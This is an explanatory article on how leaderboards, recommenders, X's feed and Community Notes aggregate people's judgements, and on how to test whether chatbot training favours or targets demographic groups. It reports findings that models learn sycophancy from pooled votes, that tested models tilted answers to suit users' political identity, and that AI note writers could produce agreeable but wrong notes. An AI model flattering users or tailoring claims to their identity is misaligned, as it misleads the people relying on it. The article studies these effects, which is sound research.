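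Khalaf and colleagues report "reversal" rates of 45% and 44% for these two contests, which are less impressive than they sound. The rate is the chance that two votes picked at random come from languages whose majorities disagree, so it cannot exceed 50%. A 7–6 split within a language counts the same as a 13–0 split, so the rate is high whenever the English majority disagrees with the majorities in the other languages, even if the margins are tiny.

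The public dataset contains votes on both versions of Maverick. In Moondra and colleagues' pooled ranking, the chat-tuned version is ninth of 52 and the released version is outside the top 15. Anyone could look for favouring more directly by comparing the two versions' results against the same opponents, separately for coding, creative writing and each common language. If the chat-tuned version did better in every category, that would suggest broad appeal. If it did better in creative writing but worse in coding, it gained votes from some uses at the expense of others.

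The test would detect only large differences. On average, each model took part in about 3,400 decisive votes, so the margin of error on its win rate is under 2 percentage points, but for a group with 5% of those votes it is between 7 and 8 points. The test would also miss any group of voters spread across languages and tasks, such as people who love emoticons. Finding such a group would require knowing which votes came from the same person.

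Arena's voters may themselves be the favoured group. They chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots, and they often judge answers to a single prompt, which they may have written as a test. People who use a chatbot at work every day may have less patience for compliments, but Arena's results won't reflect this if those people don't vote there.

### Two electorates with the same results

Nobody can tell from the results whether a leaderboard is ignoring a large minority unless they know which votes belong together. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with six imaginary models, a to f, and two electorates.

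In the divided electorate, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. The mixed electorate consists of ten groups of equal size:

| Group (10% each) | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, f, d, e |
| 2 | c, b, d, f, e, a |
| 3 | c, d, a, f, b, e |
| 4 | a, e, b, f, d, c |
| 5 | b, e, d, f, a, c |
| 6 | a, d, e, f, c, b |
| 7 | a, d, e, f, b, c |
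| 8 | b, c, e, f, a, d |
| 9 | b, c, e, f, d, a |
| 10 | a, c, d, f, e, b |

In both electorates, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins every contest 60–40. Model a beats f, for example, in groups 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10 of the mixed electorate, and among the 60% in the divided one. The Bradley–Terry model sees the same data and ranks the models from a to f both times. (Borda count, which it follows, gives the same order.)

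Suppose people try the top three models on the leaderboard, a, b and c, and keep the one they like best. Everyone in the mixed electorate finds their favourite among these three, but 40% of users in the divided electorate like these three least. Those users' favourite is model f, which is at the bottom of the leaderboard and is everyone's fourth choice in the mixed electorate.

Asking the same person about more than one pair would reveal the difference between the divided and mixed electorates. Another formula or more votes would not, as with anonymous comparisons in training data. In the divided electorate, anyone who prefers a to b also prefers e to f. In the mixed electorate, groups 1, 3 and 10 prefer a to b but f to e.

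### A leaderboard that represents minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues propose judging leaderboards by local stability, a standard from the theory of committee elections. The top k models are locally stable if, for each model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model in the top k.

The limit for a top three is one-third of users. The list a, b, c fails in the divided electorate because 40% of users prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f fixes this, since every user's favourite is then on the list. The original list passes in the mixed electorate.

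A whole leaderboard is locally stable if the top one, top two, top three and so on all pass. Small blocs get less protection than large ones. A bloc of 40% of voters can be left out of the top two but not the top three, while a bloc of 15% can be left out of the top six but not the top seven. This suits people who try several models better than people who use only the top one.

Haghtalab and colleagues also describe a method for building such a leaderboard. The method picks a few models that represent many users well, finds the users who are still badly represented, picks more models for them, and repeats. Each user has to compare several pairs of models, and the number of pairs grows roughly in line with the length of the list. Arena would therefore have to choose which models to show a person partly based on that person's earlier votes.

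The method's mathematical guarantee is weak. For a complete leaderboard, it caps the share of users who prefer an outside model at roughly 64/k instead of 1/k, where k is the number of models listed, so it sets no limit for lists of fewer than 64 models. The method did much better in simulations, including one based on Arena's data.

For that simulation, they took Arena's top 20 models and 20 largest prompt categories, and fitted a ranking of the models to each category. They then simulated users whose rankings varied randomly around their category's ranking, with each category's share of users matching its share of votes. A number between 0 and 1 set the amount of variation. At 0.1, each additional pair of models ordered differently from the category's ranking made a user's ranking ten times less likely, so users in the same category mostly agreed.

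With scatter at 0.1, the Bradley–Terry leaderboard's top four and top five both failed the test. At 0.5 only the top five failed, and at 0.9 every list passed, because users in the same category no longer agreed enough to form a large bloc. Both versions of the new method passed at every list length and level of scatter.

The simulation shows that ordinary differences between categories would make the leaderboard unstable if each category had its own loyal group of users. It doesn't show that Arena has such groups. The same person may ask for both a poem and help with code, and would then need a good model for each task, not a leaderboard that represents two kinds of people.

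### Choosing a mixture of models

Khalaf and colleagues replace the ranking with a robust lottery, which gives each model a probability of being chosen. It extends the maximal lottery, which pools everyone's votes and so can neglect a minority. A robust lottery sets the probabilities to make its lowest win rate in any group as high as possible, measured against the strongest opponent in that group.

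Suppose 70% of users prefer model X to model Y by 80–20, and the other 30% prefer Y to X by 80–20. X wins the pooled vote with 62%, so a maximal lottery always picks it, although X wins only 20% of contests against Y among the minority. A robust lottery picks each model half the time and wins 35% of contests against each group's preferred model. That is up from 20% for the minority but down from 50% for the majority, where X was matched against itself.

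Khalaf and colleagues can also set how far the mix of users might differ from the one in the data. Allowing no difference gives an ordinary maximal lottery, while allowing any mix protects the worst-off group completely, as in the example.

On Arena's votes, the maximal lottery consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The fully robust lottery mixed it with DeepSeek R1, Claude Opus 4 and Maverick. Khalaf and colleagues computed such lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. More robust lotteries had higher win rates in the languages where the maximal lottery did worst, and modestly lower ones where it did best. The gap in overall win rate between the votes used to compute the lotteries and the held-out votes also shrank, from about 6% to 2%.

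Testing on new votes makes this stronger evidence than Moondra and colleagues' coverage figures, but small samples may still account for some of the gain. A fifth of the 2,565 votes on Chinese prompts is only about two votes for each pair of models. With so few votes, any single model will probably seem to lose to some opponent by luck. A mixture is less affected by this because its result averages over several models, so it could have a better worst-case figure even if Chinese and English speakers had identical tastes. Khalaf and colleagues adjust small counts towards an even split, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

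A lottery is also an odd way to assign models to people who know what they like. In the example with X and Y, each user would get the less suitable model half the time. If users could choose, 80% of the larger group would pick X and 80% of the smaller group would pick Y. Khalaf and colleagues' mixture may therefore be more useful as a shortlist of models to try than as a rule for assigning them.

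## Recommender systems, and the Community Notes rule that requires agreement across sides

Recommender systems, which choose films, songs or social media posts for each user, also learn from many people's reactions. Unlike Arena's public data, their records show which reactions came from the same person, so a recommender can make different choices for people with different tastes. It may still serve some groups better than others. Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), uses much the same mathematics to find notes considered helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, rather than to suit individual tastes.

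### Users with unusual tastes

The standard method of collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the reactions of people with similar tastes. One version learns a few numbers for each user and each film, then multiplies them to predict a rating. If one of a film's numbers comes to describe how violent it is, the matching number for a user describes how much that user enjoys violence.

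A film's numbers are the same for every user, so the majority's ratings can dominate them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the system can store only one number per film, and 90 users give a film five stars while 10 give it one. The number with the smallest squared error is 4.6, which is 0.4 stars too low for the majority and 3.6 too high for the minority. *Leave No User Behind* (2021) calls the tendency to give typical users better recommendations "mainstream bias", and warns that it could make news recommenders less open to minority opinions.

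However, the largest group does not always get the best recommendations. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, compared the accuracy of recommendations by age and gender, using film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm. Accuracy differed between men and women in both datasets and between age groups in one, but larger groups got more accurate recommendations only some of the time. These measurements have a known weakness because such tests usually hide some of the items a user chose and check whether the system recommends them, which makes people who like popular items look easy to serve.

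Later work suggests that pooling hurts some small groups. Ungruh (2025) reports that only about 4% of users in a widely used MovieLens dataset are under 18, and 8% in one from Last.fm. Schedl and Bauer (2019) tailored a music recommender to each age group on Last.fm. Results improved for every group up to 18 and got worse for adults, so young listeners had apparently been losing out by sharing a system with adults. Adults may have done worse because dividing them by age left less data to learn from.

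*Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a remedy that needs no demographic labels. The method treats the users who get the least accurate recommendations as the unusual ones and gives them more weight in training, which made quality more even across users. In the film example, giving each member of the minority nine times the usual weight would move the number from 4.6 to 3, which is two stars off for everybody. A system with more numbers per film could serve both groups with smaller errors. But some people get poor recommendations because their choices are erratic, and giving them more weight would mostly add noise.

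### What Twitter's feed amplified

Social media platforms rarely ask users to rate posts. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this gave people what they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the posts in random order.

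| Judgement by participants | Algorithm's posts compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | 0.47 standard deviations higher |
| Anger expressed, political posts | 0.75 higher |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | 0.24 higher |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | 0.06 higher |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | 0.18 lower |

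If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a post chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than a recent one about 63% of the time. The algorithm's political posts also made people feel worse about their opponents. Users engaged more with the algorithm's feed, even though they said they wanted its political posts less. The study covered one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall.

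Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's posts by what that person said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore produce a calmer feed that is more sympathetic to their own side. But there were only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and few of those may have been civil posts from the other side.

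### A personalised feed can still have a common lean

Engagement ranking targets each user by design, predicting their behaviour and choosing posts accordingly. There is some evidence that Twitter's algorithm adapted to users' politics. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi found in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (2023) that it gave 51 far-left participants about 22% more exposure to posts from far-left accounts they followed. It seemed to give them 11% less exposure to posts from right-leaning accounts they followed, though that figure could be due to chance.

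But a personalised feed can also lean the same way for everyone, which is closer to favouring one group. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted traditional news media. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that matter most to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

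This lean could come from the users, the design of the algorithm or the supply of posts, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suspect that replies contribute to the lean. They compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in posts that the algorithm promoted. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, so the promoted posts conflicted less with Republicans' values. In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

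People often reply to posts they object to, and X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a pleasant post and a 2% chance of replying angrily to an irritating one. The pleasant post scores 0.30 and the irritating one scores 0.02 × 27 = 0.54, so the irritating post ranks higher. Epstein and colleagues found that, on average, the posts Democrats replied to clashed with their values, while the posts Republicans replied to did not. Only about 65 of the 961 reactions they could analyse (6.8%) were replies, which is too few to establish the cause of this difference.

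Engagement also complicates the comparison with elections because people can engage with posts they disapprove of. A bloc that replies furiously to its opponents' posts is very responsive, because its behaviour changes the ranking, but it gets more of what it dislikes. Someone who looked only at engagement figures could therefore misidentify the favoured bloc.

Limiting the influence of the most active users may help. Researchers at Northwestern University (2026) tested a feed that ranked very frequent posters and toxic posts lower. People saw less toxic content than with an engagement-based feed and enjoyed the platform about as much.

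### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter began testing Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rule that replaced this one. It starts with a prediction of every rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

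predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how often people rate notes as helpful. A rater's leniency is how much more readily they do this than other raters. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint, a single number that may be positive or negative. The product of the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The system estimates these viewpoints from patterns of agreement among raters, without data on anyone's politics.

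The approval that remains after these adjustments is the note's helpfulness score, and only this score can qualify the note to appear under the post. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40. Community Notes estimates the product of viewpoints to remove its effect from the score, whereas a film recommender would use that product to decide what to show each person.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.4 and all raters are equally lenient. Raters on side A have a viewpoint of 1, and those on side B have a viewpoint of −1. Suppose also that there are two notes, and 90% of each note's ratings are "helpful".

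| | Helpful ratings from A | Helpful ratings from B | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 | 0.09 | No |
| Two-sided note | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.43 | Yes |

The old 84% rule would have shown both notes. Under the new rule, a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5 would predict the first note's ratings almost exactly, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for side A and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for side B. The figures in the table are slightly lower because the fitting procedure penalises large numbers. Another 1,000 helpful ratings from A would leave the note's helpfulness at about 0.1. The note would be shown only if all ten raters from B approved it, because with nine its helpfulness would fall just short of 0.40.

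If nobody from B had rated the note, it would be impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether A liked its quality or its politics. The procedure penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint, so it attributes five-sixths of the extra approval to viewpoint, and the note still fails. A note therefore needs approval from raters with different viewpoints to pass.

Under this rule, a writer gains little by favouring the larger bloc, and the smaller bloc has almost a veto. Like the leaderboards designed to represent minorities, the rule works only if the system records which ratings came from the same person.

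### Whether both sides liked the result

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested the rule by surveying users who were not Birdwatch contributors. Democrats were about 3 percentage points more likely to find the notes it selected helpful than those chosen by the alternatives, and Republicans were about 10 points more likely. The gains in both groups are evidence of broad appeal, but the two groups remained far apart. In a later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

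People who saw notes selected by the new rule were also 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, compared with 22% for the old rule. The 41% figure is probably too high, because Wojcik and colleagues used the same survey to choose among several methods. In the next survey, which used different notes, the reduction was 26%.

### Notes written by AI

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (June 2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed letting AI models write notes while people continued to decide which ones to show. They also proposed training the models on people's ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. This resembles RLHF, except that the reward would come from agreement across viewpoints instead of pooled approval.

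X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025, and anyone can now apply to run one. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the US think tank R Street, found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes between then and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of their notes publicly, more than double the rate for human notes. By May, eight AI accounts were writing half of the notes that appeared, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026).

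Much of this success may come from choosing the right posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have questioned or requested notes on, while people can write about any post. When Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 18.0% of the human notes were shown, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. That human rate is about twice what R Street found for human notes in general. But comparing the AI and human rates is unfair to the AI, which usually submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings.

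The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to X itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), whose team at SpaceXAI runs it, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note. Two versions of the chatbot Grok, one specially trained on what raters had found helpful, then write drafts, and other models reject weak ones. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

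In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, but received 22% of all ratings. Early deletion partly explains its low share of ratings, since a deleted note stops collecting them. On 30% of the posts with a successful note, only people had proposed notes. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than just before the first AI writer arrived. AI writers probably account for much of that increase, but comparing two dates can't show how many notes people would have written without them.

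These results don't show that training on ratings gave the notes broader appeal, because the Community Writer also selects posts, filters drafts and deletes failures. Miller and colleagues could test this by having the system submit notes from both versions of Grok on a random 10% of posts. Comparing the paired notes separately for raters on each side would show whether the trained version gains approval from both sides.

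An AI writer can also raise its success rate by avoiding posts on which the two sides are unlikely to agree. On the largest list, the Community Writer's first filter discarded 83% of posts, including about a quarter of those on which a human note later succeeded. The filter saves raters' time, but it may leave the most divisive subjects to people. So far, the AI's advantage seems to extend beyond easy subjects. Among notes that raters had definitely accepted or rejected, R Street found that 89% of AI notes and 69% of human notes succeeded, and AI also did better on political topics.

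An AI trained on agreement could learn to write notes that reassure both sides but are wrong. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% of the notes were entirely accurate, but that study came out before AI writers joined Community Notes.

Chatbot developers would have to collect data differently to use such a score. Wojcik and colleagues kept only raters who had given at least ten ratings and notes that had received at least five, whereas most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single judge. The rule also suits notes better than matters of taste, because everyone sees the same note under a post, while a chatbot could give two people different answers on a matter of taste.

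### Useful notes that never appear

Most notes never reach a verdict. Even among human notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, Miller and colleagues found that raters accepted 10.4% and rejected 9.0%, leaving about 80% undecided. R Street's figures imply that about 80% of AI notes also remained undecided, so its 89% success rate covers only the remaining fifth or so. Some of the undecided notes must have been accurate and useful but did not get enough support from one side.

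Wojcik and colleagues accepted that the rule would miss some good notes because they thought showing a bad one was worse. Lowering the threshold would let more useful notes through, along with more that appeal to only one side. Disagreement is also only one reason notes stay undecided. In June 2026, 54% of all undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for success. More raters would help these notes without any change to the rule.

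Finding those raters may be difficult. Indicator reports that the numbers of contributors and ratings fell in the three months after X let users ask Grok to check posts, though this doesn't show that Grok caused the decline. AI writers add more notes, but people still have to rate them.

### Divisions the viewpoint score misses

A note can satisfy both sides and still be useless to a third group. In the worked example, one rater from each side found the two-sided note unhelpful. Those two raters might both come from the country the note describes and know that the note is misleading. The system treats their shared objection as noise because they fall on opposite sides of the only division it measures. *Community Notes by X*, an essay on the algorithm, raises a similar concern about using agreement across a single left–right divide as a proxy for quality.

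When Wojcik and colleagues added a second viewpoint number, the prediction error fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. That was a good reason to use one number in 2022, when all the contributors were in the US and there were few ratings to learn from. It is a much weaker reason to use one in a worldwide programme, where people may divide over a war or a religion in ways that don't match American politics. But each added division would create another group whose approval a note needs, so even fewer notes would appear.

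Another part of the 2022 method could work against small blocs. After a first round of scoring, it removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, then scored the notes again. This filter and a related check on note writers removed about half of the raters. The rater filter was meant to exclude careless and hostile people, but it would also exclude a bloc that regularly disagrees with both main sides.

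### Organised voting

The formula resists organised support for a note much better than organised opposition to it. A thousand supporters from side A can't get the one-sided note shown. But if two more raters from A judged the two-sided note unhelpful, its helpfulness would fall from 0.43 to 0.37, and it would no longer be shown.

People have tried to exploit this. The *Columbia Journalism Review* describes a note that raters accepted within about three hours. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked its followers to vote against it, and about a day later the note lost its "helpful" status. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least 20 other appeals by this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, since a note can also lose its status as ordinary ratings come in.

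AI writers may withdraw notes more readily than human writers do. The Community Writer sometimes deletes its own notes after only three or four ratings, so a few hostile early raters could get a note removed before most people had a chance to judge it. But the model that decides on deletions takes account of raters' viewpoints, which should make it less sensitive to opposition from one side.

The filters on raters also offer some protection. In the 2022 version, a new account had no influence until it had rated at least ten notes, and an account that often voted against the eventual verdict lost its influence, so an organiser would need followers who already had good records as raters. X also publishes the ratings, so outsiders can look for accounts that repeatedly vote together.

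## HUMAINE and a test for favouring or targeting

HUMAINE, a leaderboard of chatbots, starts from known groups of people, whereas Community Notes has to infer from ratings who usually disagrees with whom. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, runs HUMAINE and publishes separate rankings by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The rankings differ between groups, most by age, but they cover only finished models. To find out whether training favoured or targeted a group, researchers would have to compare a model with its earlier version, change the cues about the user, and retrain the model with the raters weighted differently.

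### How HUMAINE ranks models

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Prolific recruited them from 22 groups: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. One person could belong to several groups.

Each participant chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, which went to two anonymous models at once. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style. HUMAINE's participants did not seek out a site that compares chatbots, as Arena's voters do, although they did sign up for paid studies.

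Petrova and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups:

advantage = difference in skill + (difference in adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics) / √3

The chances of a win, a tie and a loss are then proportional to e^advantage, ν and e^(−advantage), where ν sets how common ties are. If evenly matched models tie 10% of the time, an advantage of 0.2 gives 54% wins, 36% losses and 10% ties.

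The formula is hierarchical, so the votes also determine how large the adjustments for each characteristic tend to be. The age adjustments can be large if age groups differ consistently. Otherwise, the fitting procedure pulls them towards zero, so a few odd votes can't create a big difference between groups. The overall ranking weights each group's adjustments by its share of the population in census data. Because the formula only adds the adjustments together, a taste found only among young conservatives, for example, would mostly disappear.

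### The age gap

On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did better with older people.

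As on Arena, ranks exaggerate small differences. The margins of error for the overall scores of Magistral, Grok 4 and Grok 3 overlapped, and many models further down were practically tied. If neighbouring models are half a point apart, a change of a point and a half moves a model three places.

Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, but these were spread across 28 models, so the average model appeared in only about 130 to 190 comparisons per group. With so few, a simple comparison between two groups can reliably detect only gaps of about 14 to 17 points or more in a model's win rate. The hierarchical method does better because it uses everyone's votes to estimate each model's skill. Magistral also did worse with older raters in both countries, which is some reassurance.

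The small difference between politics and ethnicity deserves no weight, because ethnic groups disagreed more than political groups in an earlier analysis of 27 models, Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025). According to the same post, the differences between groups were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

### Later results, and Prolific's interest in them

By June 2026, HUMAINE covered 51 models. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* ranks three newer Gemini models in the top three places and Claude Fable 5 fourth, with Gemini 2.5 Pro down to fifth. By late November, Prolific had listed no newer general report on it.

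According to the June report, demographics matter little, with age, country, education and ethnicity together explaining only about 1% of how people judge. But in the detailed results, the 1% refers to how engaged raters were, measured by how much they wrote in optional comments, and not to which chatbot they preferred. A separate result better supports the view that demographics matter little, since demographic groups barely differed in how their ratings of particular qualities related to their overall choice.

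A slight difference in taste can change a ranking when models are nearly tied. Prolific reports that DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's leading Qwen model rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models do better in the UK. But knowing that a rater is British does little to help predict their vote.

Prolific also found that people slightly prefer flattery. With the two models' overall strength held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in sycophancy raised an answer's odds of winning by 12%, enough to turn an even contest into 53–47. Prolific concludes that a model would learn sycophancy from pooled votes, although it did not train one. It also does not break the preference down by group, so the figure could reflect a mild preference shared by everyone or a strong one in a minority.

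Prolific has a commercial interest in these questions. It sells human feedback for AI training and lets customers choose the raters by demographics, language, expertise and other characteristics. Prolific's *Training data from verified domain experts* promises, "Your reward model learns from the populations you choose." Sinha (2025) writes in *Prolific in 2025* that the company is applying its HUMAINE expertise to customers' training and evaluation projects. A finding that unrepresentative raters hide important differences helps to sell these services. The June report's claim that demographics explain little is less helpful for sales, though Prolific could profit from that too, since it can recruit raters by personality.

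Outsiders can check some of this because Prolific has published the votes and descriptions of the conversations. It withholds the conversations themselves so that developers can't train models to do well on them.

### Why different tastes do not show favouring

HUMAINE does not show that Mistral targeted young people. Magistral may have appealed to them for reasons unrelated to training on approval. Participants watched the answers appear in real time, for instance, so a fast model could have done well with impatient people. They also chose their own topics. Health was the most common, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sport at 8.8%. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about sport, the two groups could have ranked the models differently even if they would have judged every answer the same way.

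A gap between groups after training also doesn't indicate what training did. Suppose 60% of younger people and 50% of older people approve of a finished chatbot. At least three histories could have led there:

| Approval before training (younger, older) | Group gains (younger, older) | What training did |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40% | +10, +10 | Gave the chatbot broad appeal |
| 50%, 55% | +10, −5 | Favoured younger people |
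| 65%, 30% | −5, +20 | Favoured older people |

In the last case, training favoured the group that still likes the chatbot less.

Finding the same pattern in many models would not settle the matter either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' opinions with those of different demographic groups. Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the reward model, but the order of the groups, from most to least agreement, was fairly consistent across models. Developers may have hired similar raters, or the order may come from pretraining.

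### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A test for favouring or targeting needs three kinds of evidence, because each explanation predicts a different combination of results:

| | Broad appeal | Favouring a bloc | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in people's own conversations | Rises in every group | Rises more in the favoured bloc, and may fall elsewhere | May rise in every group |
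| Changing the cues about the user | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Changes the answer, and does so more than before training |
| Giving one group's ratings more weight in training | Makes little difference | Moves everyone's answers towards that group's taste | Makes little difference if the cues identify the groups well |

Extra weight makes little difference to targeting because a group that the cues identify can get the answers it prefers even if it is very small, as the 2% of simulated therapy users did.

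The researchers should choose the groups before they see any results. Suppose they choose people aged 18–34 and people aged 55 and over, and decide that a difference of 5 points would matter. They then need two versions of the same chatbot, from just before and just after its training on approval. People in both groups supply questions, both versions answer them, and people in both groups choose the answer they prefer without knowing which version wrote it. If the newer version wins 58% of the time with younger raters and 47% with older ones, training has made the chatbot's answers more appealing to younger raters and slightly less appealing to older ones.

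Both groups should judge answers to both sets of questions, to separate differences in what they prefer from differences in what they ask about. If the newer version wins 60% of the time on younger people's questions and 50% on older people's, regardless of who is judging, the chatbot has improved more at the things younger people ask about. The two groups want different answers if, on the same questions, it wins 60% of the time with younger raters and 50% with older raters. HUMAINE can't separate these possibilities directly, since participants judged only their own conversations. The disadvantage of sharing questions is that people may be careless when judging answers to somebody else's medical problem.

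Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, compared four small open models before and after training them to answer as each of 13 American demographic groups would. They trained a separate copy of each model for each group, using DPO on data from opinion polls rather than pooled approval. They measured how often a model's preferred position was the group's most common answer.

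Every group's match improved, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened for all five characteristics studied. For politics, gender and marital status, the widening was too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. Women's match improved about three times as much as men's, although both groups had the same amount of training data.

These gains can't have come from groups competing for influence, because each copy was trained on only one group's opinions. Some groups' opinions seem to have been easier for the models to learn. Unequal gains after training on pooled approval are therefore a reason to investigate further, but they don't prove that one group increased its influence at another's expense.

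### How many votes the comparison needs

For two groups that each split roughly evenly, the number of votes needed is

votes per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / gap²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a 5-point gap between the groups' win rates takes about 1,570 votes per group, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 4,360.

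To measure group gain directly, researchers can ask different people whether they approve of each version. Detecting a 5-point difference between two groups' gains then takes about 3,140 ratings of each version from each group, which is four times as many judgements as in the head-to-head comparison. In return, the researchers learn how many people approve of the chatbot. They can't learn this from a win rate, which could rise because people find the new version slightly less bad.

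The formula assumes that votes are independent, but one person's votes tend to resemble each other. If each person votes five times and the correlation between a person's votes is 0.1, the number of votes needed rises by 40%, from 1,570 to about 2,200.

Testing many groups further raises the number of votes needed. HUMAINE's 22 groups form 231 pairs. If none of them really differed, testing each pair at a 5% error rate would produce about 12 apparent differences. Even with only 22 planned comparisons, detecting a 5-point gap while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm near 5% would take about 3,030 votes per group.

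Overlap between groups can also create misleading gaps. Suppose a new version wins 60% of the time with younger people and 50% with older people, and politics makes no difference. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans are young, the version will win 56% of the time with Democrats and 54% with Republicans. In a large study, this political gap would be statistically significant even though age explains all of it. HUMAINE's formula can correct for this because it estimates the effects of age and politics together.

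A small group's approval can change greatly with little effect on the pooled score. If approval rises from 10% to 90% in a group with 2% of the raters, and nobody else's changes, pooled approval rises by 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 percentage points. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 15,300 ratings of each version. If the researchers knew who belonged to the group, ten ratings of each version from its members would usually be enough.

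Finding the members is harder. To get 20 raters from a 2% group, researchers would need to recruit about 1,000 people at random. To collect 1,570 votes from the group at one vote each, they would need about 78,500 people, unless they could recruit members directly. Subgroups in existing studies can be very small. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), which tested models that choose social media posts, had 17 people in its Asian subgroup.

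### Changing the cues about the user

To test for targeting, the researchers keep the question fixed and change what they tell the chatbot about the person asking. They might attach a profile of a 25-year-old to one copy of a question and a profile of a 65-year-old to another. Language models' answers vary even when the prompt is the same, so the researchers also need several answers to each copy. They then check whether answers to different profiles differ more than repeated answers to the same profile.

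Reading one answer at a time isn't enough to tell whether a model is tailoring its answers to the user. All the models that Fu and colleagues tested tilted their answers to suit a user's political identity, but AI judges found that only 30% of those answers ignored trade-offs or treated one position as the only defensible one. The figure was 18% when the models knew nothing about the user and 38% when the user stated an opinion. Most of the answers looked balanced, so somebody who saw only one version would often have had little reason to suspect that it depended on the user.

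A search for targeting should also use the kind of answer that people receive, because a model might choose the same multiple-choice letter for everyone and still write very different advice. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found almost no effect of identity on answers to survey questions. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older small model, replacing the user's entire demographic identity moved the predicted answers by only 3.9% of their total error. That test measured the probability of each multiple-choice letter, whereas Fu and colleagues had models write commentary.

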